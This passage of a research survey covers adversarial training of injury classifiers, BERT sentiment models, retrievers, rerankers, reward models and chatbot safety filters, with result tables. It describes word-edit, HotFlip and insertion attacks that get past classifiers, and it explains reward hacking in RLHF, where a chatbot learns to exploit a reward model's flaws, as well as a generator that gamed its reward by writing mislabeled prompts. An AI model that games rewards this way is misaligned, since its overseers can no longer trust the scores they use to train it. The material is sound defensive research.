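Adversarial training doubled the time people needed to find a failure, but they still found one in under an hour. Some protection carried over between attacks, since training on the handwritten examples and paraphrases already slowed the tool-assisted attack. Snippets that fooled the final classifier also fooled the earlier ones nearly as often, so most of the remaining failures were old ones, and training had not simply moved the boundary closer to other texts.

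The contractors tended to submit borderline cases, such as injuries that a sentence only implied. When the researchers used the same tool, they found that the classifier also missed injuries that were more direct. Searches may therefore have taken longer partly because the classifier had learned to recognise the contractors' style.

On ordinary snippets, every version of the classifier missed only two or three of 2,447 injuries, mainly because the threshold was strict. The final classifier rejected any snippet to which it gave more than a 0.18% probability of injury, so a snippet passed only if the score for "no injury" exceeded the score for "injury" by at least ln(0.9982/0.0018), or about 6.3. An attacker has to produce that margin whatever kind of edit they use. The classifier also rejected 24.5% of harmless snippets, about the same as the 25.5% before adversarial training. The story-writing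 model could propose another sentence, so readers liked the filtered stories about as much as unfiltered ones. A filter on people's own messages could not acceptably reject a quarter of the harmless ones.

Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, used the same human-written attacks to test classifiers that had never trained on an altered text. They compared perturbed embeddings with perturbations to a hidden layer. If *f* stands for the layers before the perturbation and *g* for those after it, the hidden-layer method minimises

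min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(g(f(X) + δ), y) ]

Deeper layers represent the meaning of a text more compactly, so one small change there might correspond to many different edits. On the injury task, the team plotted robustness against clean performance for many training settings. Perturbing the third of 24 layers improved the area under the curve of best trade-offs by only 1.1% more than perturbing the embeddings did.

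The drawback was clearer in the same experiment on photographs, where adversarial training on pixels left most of the saved networks less robust to 18 unfamiliar attacks than before. A robust region can apparently shrink in directions the training didn't cover.

### Matching clean and attacked representations

Word-substitution attacks differ in where they find their synonyms, but they may all disturb a model in a similar way. Formento, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *SemRoDe*, found that rewritten texts formed separate clusters among BERT's final representations, away from the clusters of the original texts. The last layer had learned to divide only the original clusters. SemRoDe trains the model to make the two sets of representations overlap:

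loss on the original texts + λ · (distance between the clean and attacked sets)

For the distance, the team had most success with maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It uses a function k(u, v) that is 1 when two points coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart. If h stands for clean representations and a for attacked ones, then

MMD² = average k(h, h′) + average k(a, a′) − 2 · average k(h, a)

Suppose each representation is a single number, with a positive text at 0, a negative text at 1, and their rewrites at 3 and 4 respectively. With k(u, v) = exp(−(u − v)²/2), the first two averages are 0.80 each and the third is 0.04, so MMD² is about 1.53. MMD² falls to zero if training moves each rewrite to the position of its original text. It is also zero if each rewrite moves to the position of the other text, but then the classifier gets both rewrites wrong. Formento and colleagues acknowledge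 that the measure ignores the classes and that this may limit robustness.

They used one attack to generate rewrites of 10% of the training texts, trained BERT on film-review snippets, and tested it against four attacks. The attack columns show the percentage accuracy under attack.

| Training | Clean | PWWS | BERT-Attack | TextFooler | TextBugger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.0 | 21.2 | 32.6 | 13.8 | 5.8 |
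| TextFooler rewrites added | 85.6 | 21.0 | 31.6 | 11.8 | 4.0 |
| A2T | 86.8 | 18.0 | 32.6 | 13.8 | 3.8 |
| FreeLB++ | 84.2 | 26.6 | 32.4 | 16.4 | 3.8 |
| SemRoDe with PWWS | 86.0 | 37.0 | 45.8 | 38.2 | 28.2 |
| SemRoDe with BERT-Attack | 85.8 | 38.2 | 46.6 | 40.0 | 29.4 |
| SemRoDe with TextFooler | 85.8 | 37.8 | 44.6 | 39.0 | 28.6 |
| SemRoDe with TextBugger | 85.8 | 37.4 | 47.6 | 39.4 | 28.8 |

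The choice of training attack made almost no difference. Under TextFooler, for example, the model trained on TextFooler's rewrites kept 39.0%, and those trained on other attacks kept 38.2% to 40.0%. Adding TextFooler's rewrites to the training set in the usual way gave no protection, even against TextFooler.

When SemRoDe used plain L2 distance instead of MMD, its accuracy under TextFooler fell to 8.0%, below that of ordinary BERT. SemRoDe took 3.4 times as long as ordinary training, including the time to create the rewrites, while FreeLB++ took 12.7 times as long.

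However, all four attacks mainly replace words, and Formento and colleagues ran them with the same greedy search and limits. The researchers expect no protection against perturbed embeddings, which the model never saw in training. In *destroR*, training Bangla classifiers on one attack also made other attacks less successful, which the paper attributes to changes that the attacks share. The experiment had no matching test of undefended models, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

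*Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) tests transfer over a wider range and finds that protection carried over well within a family of attacks but much less well between families. It compares a BERT spam filter trained against a full set of attacks with one trained against a minimal set that included inserted characters. On five unfamiliar attacks of the same type, the second filter came within 2.3 points of the first. The gap was 4.0 points when the attacker reordered the text and 19.8 points when the attacker used homoglyphs, which are characters that look alike but have different codes.

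### From labels to scores

Tamber and colleagues examined transfer in three kinds of model that give a text a score instead of a label:

- A dense retriever, used in search, turns the query and each passage into separate vectors and scores the passage by the cosine similarity between them.
- A reranker reads the query and one passage together and scores how relevant the passage is. It reorders the passages that a retriever has found.
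- A reward model reads a prompt and an answer and scores the answer's quality. Developers use these scores to train chatbots.

A score has no decision boundary by itself, but a comparison between two scores does. During training, a reward model sees two answers to the same prompt, one that people chose and one that they rejected. The loss treats the pair as a two-class problem:

probability that the chosen answer is better = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s₊ − s₋)))

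Here s₊ is the score of the chosen answer and s₋ is the score of the rejected one. With the scores from the film-review example, 2.1 and 0.4, the probability is again 0.85. The boundary lies where the two scores are equal. An attacker crosses the boundary by editing the rejected answer until it outscores the chosen one, and the margin is the size of the smallest edit that does this.

The team used three attacks that edit an irrelevant passage or a rejected answer. "Simple edits" insert, delete or swap characters and words. HotFlip uses gradients to choose replacement tokens, and masked-model substitution uses words that a language model predicts from the context. An attack on a retriever or reranker succeeds only if the altered passage ranks first.

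Two other attacks insert text. One adds an unrelated sentence to a good passage or answer and succeeds if the score rises at all, since the addition can only make the text worse. The other puts the search query into an irrelevant passage and succeeds if the passage then ranks first.

To train against simple edits, HotFlip or inserted sentences, Tamber and colleagues altered each training text once and added the penalty

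w · max(0, s(altered text) − s(original text))²

An alteration that raises a score from 0.4 to 0.9 incurs a penalty of 0.25w, and one that lowers the score incurs none. They also tried one-step PGD on the embeddings and a penalty for scoring a text and its paraphrase differently. They trained each kind of model at three strengths by varying w or, for PGD, the radius ε.

### Which protection carries over

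The next table gives rank correlations between the strength of training and the models' robustness. A figure near 1 means robustness rose steadily with training strength, one near 0 means there was no steady trend, and a negative one means robustness fell. Tamber and colleagues measured robustness to edits mainly by how many steps the attack needed. For inserted text they used the attack's success rate, so the table reverses the sign of those correlations to make a positive figure always mean that robustness rose with training strength.

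| Model and attack | Trained on simple edits | HotFlip | PGD | Inserted text | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever: simple edits | 0.97 | 0.37 | 0.75 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| Retriever: HotFlip | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Retriever: masked-model | 0.68 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Retriever: inserted sentence | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.58 | 0.96 | 0.35 |
| Retriever: inserted query | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.06 | 0.58 | 0.10 |
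| Reranker: simple edits | 0.94 | 0.59 | 0.68 | −0.20 | −0.18 |
| Reranker: HotFlip | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.38 | −0.06 | −0.24 |
| Reranker: masked-model | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Reranker: inserted sentence | −0.32 | −0.05 | 0.17 | 0.76 | 0.11 |
| Reranker: inserted query | −0.03 | 0.12 | −0.20 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| Reward model: simple edits | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.14 |
| Reward model: HotFlip | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.01 |
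| Reward model: masked-model | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.09 |
| Reward model: inserted sentence | 0.17 | 0.28 | −0.07 | 0.42 | 0.03 |

Training on simple edits or HotFlip helped protect all three kinds of model against all three editing attacks. It did not reliably help against inserted text, and rerankers trained harder on simple edits became more vulnerable to inserted sentences. Training on inserted text did little to protect retrievers and rerankers against the editing attacks, but it protected reward models against them better than PGD did. Training on paraphrases gave little protection against any of the attacks.

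A high correlation shows that an effect is consistent, but the effect can still be small. HotFlip training on retrievers correlates at 0.81 with robustness to HotFlip, but at medium strength it raised the average number of steps the attack needed only from 16.2 to 18.4.

### Combined training and a long search

Since each method left gaps, Tamber and colleagues combined all of them except paraphrasing. Every training text received the PGD perturbation and, to save computation, only one of the other changes, chosen at random: a simple edit, a HotFlip swap or an insertion.

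They then attacked the models with a much longer search than most earlier studies used. The search keeps the 16 best versions of a text and tries 16 new edits of each, for a total of 256 candidates per step. With up to 512 steps, it can try 131,072 candidates for one text, far more than TextFooler's several hundred queries per film review.

With the smaller budget from the previous section, the attack kept 8 versions and tried 8 edits of each for up to 128 steps. Under that budget, strong training on simple edits appeared to cut the attack's success rate against a retriever from 72.2% to 9.3%. With the full budget, the rate fell only from 99.7% to 78.0%.

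This table gives attack success rates, in per cent, for medium-strength combined training under the full budget. The last row gives performance on normal tasks, measured by the quality of the top ten search results for retrievers and rerankers, and by the share of preferred answers that reward models identify.

| Attack | Retriever: ordinary | Combined | Reranker: ordinary | Combined | Reward model: ordinary | Combined |
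|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple edits | 99.7 | 93.5 | 94.2 | 80.8 | 93.3 | 62.7 |
| HotFlip | 100 | 100 | 97.9 | 94.5 | 95.3 | 64.7 |
| Masked-model | 100 | 100 | 93.8 | 92.4 | 99.3 | 97.0 |
| Inserted sentence | 31.2 | 10.4 | 21.1 | 0.32 | 2.33 | 0.03 |
| Inserted query | 4.31 | 1.28 | 3.08 | 0.03 | – | – |
| Effectiveness | 57.0 | 57.7 | 61.5 | 62.4 | 63.3 | 62.9 |

Combined training nearly eliminated successful insertions for rerankers and reward models. It slightly improved the performance of retrievers and rerankers on their normal tasks, but lowered that of reward models by 0.4 points. The masked-model attack, which none of the training methods used, still succeeded against 97.0% of the rejected answers.

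Combined training moved the boundary even for the masked-model attack on reward models. The average number of steps rose from 48.6 to 83.1, counting a failed attack as 512 steps. Successful attacks took about 45 steps on average before combined training and about 70 after it. The robust region grew by about half in this direction, but not enough to stop an attacker with 512 steps. Some of these successes may not be errors by the reward model, because words that fit the context can add content that deserves a higher score.

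Strong HotFlip training alone protected the reward model against three kinds of attack better than the medium-strength combination of methods did. It cut the success rate of simple edits to 30.3%, of HotFlip to 42.0% and of masked-model substitution to 89.7%. The model identified preferred answers about as well as with the combination, at 62.8%. Its weakness was inserted sentences, which still succeeded 1.04% of the time. Combined training gave broader protection, but the strength of the training mattered as much as the mix of methods.

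### Reward models under pressure from the model they train

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a developer trains a chatbot to write answers that a reward model scores highly. If the reward model overrates some kinds of poor answer, the chatbot can learn to write them, which researchers call reward hacking. RLHF therefore acts as an attack on the reward model even when no person is trying to fool it, because training is a long search for inputs on the wrong side of the reward model's boundary.

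Tamber and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with an ordinary reward model and with two adversarially trained ones, of medium and high strength. Another language model then compared the resulting chatbots' answers to 1,774 prompts. With a weak penalty for departing from the original chatbot, the chatbot trained with the medium-strength reward model won 46.3% of comparisons and the one trained with the ordinary reward model won 42.6%, with the rest tied. With twice the penalty, the figures were 46.1% and 39.9%. The differences are statistically significant but small, averaging 0.07 and 0.10 points on a scale from −2 to 2.

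The chatbots trained with the more robust reward models also tended to stay closer to the original chatbot, which fits the idea that they exploited fewer flaws in the reward models. Robustness itself probably contributed to the gain. Higher accuracy on ordinary comparisons might explain part of it, since medium-strength training raised this reward model's accuracy from 66.9% to 67.8%, but the high-strength version reached only 67.1% and produced an equally good chatbot.

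*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) generates its training examples with a similar search. It uses reinforcement learning to train a second model to produce answers that exploit the reward model's errors, then adds those answers to the reward model's training data. The paper reports that this training made reward models harder to exploit and led to better chatbots. Tamber and colleagues point out that the paper did not test the reward models against standard attacks such as token swaps.

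### False alarms and computing costs in safety filters

Chatbot developers also use classifiers to detect harmful requests and answers. Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training*, describe work at Apple on a moderation classifier with 300 million parameters. They fine-tuned a larger language model on prompts that were difficult for the classifier, used it to write 10,000 new prompts, and trained the classifier on those.

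On ToxicChat, a collection of real messages to chatbots, the classifier's F1 score fell from 0.686 to 0.572. F1 falls when a classifier misses harmful prompts or flags harmless ones at its chosen threshold. But the area under the precision–recall curve, which covers every possible threshold, rose from 0.737 to 0.783. The classifier had become better at ranking harmful prompts above harmless ones, but its threshold apparently needed adjusting. Resetting the threshold after adversarial training might avoid the loss in F1. On three other test sets, F1 rose by 0.02 to 0.035.

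Further rounds made the classifier worse. Ilin and colleagues next used reinforcement learning to reward the generator for prompts that raised the classifier's loss. After two rounds, F1 on ToxicChat was 0.470 and the area under the curve was 0.694. They inspected the output and found that the generator had learned to raise the loss by writing safe prompts where it should have written unsafe ones, and the reverse, which made the labels wrong.

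Anthropic has published costs for the filters that protect its Claude models. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the filters raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 real conversations and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, compared that design with three newer ones:

| Design | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Share of real traffic refused |
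|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for questions and answers | 100 | 0.073% |
| One filter that reads both together | 150 | 0.038% |
| A small filter, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| A linear probe, then a filter | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The linear probe works like the last layer of a text classifier. It needs almost no extra compute because it uses hidden representations that the protected model has already computed. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the system then combines the two scores. The newest design adds less than 1% to the compute needed to run the model, compared with about 24% for the older design.

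The newest design flags one exchange in 2,000, or 0.05%. Even if all of these were false alarms, the rate would be far below the 24.5% in Ziegler and colleagues' experiment. These filters learn from synthetic examples based on a written set of rules. The figures cover the whole system, so they don't show how many of the false alarms come from adversarial training.
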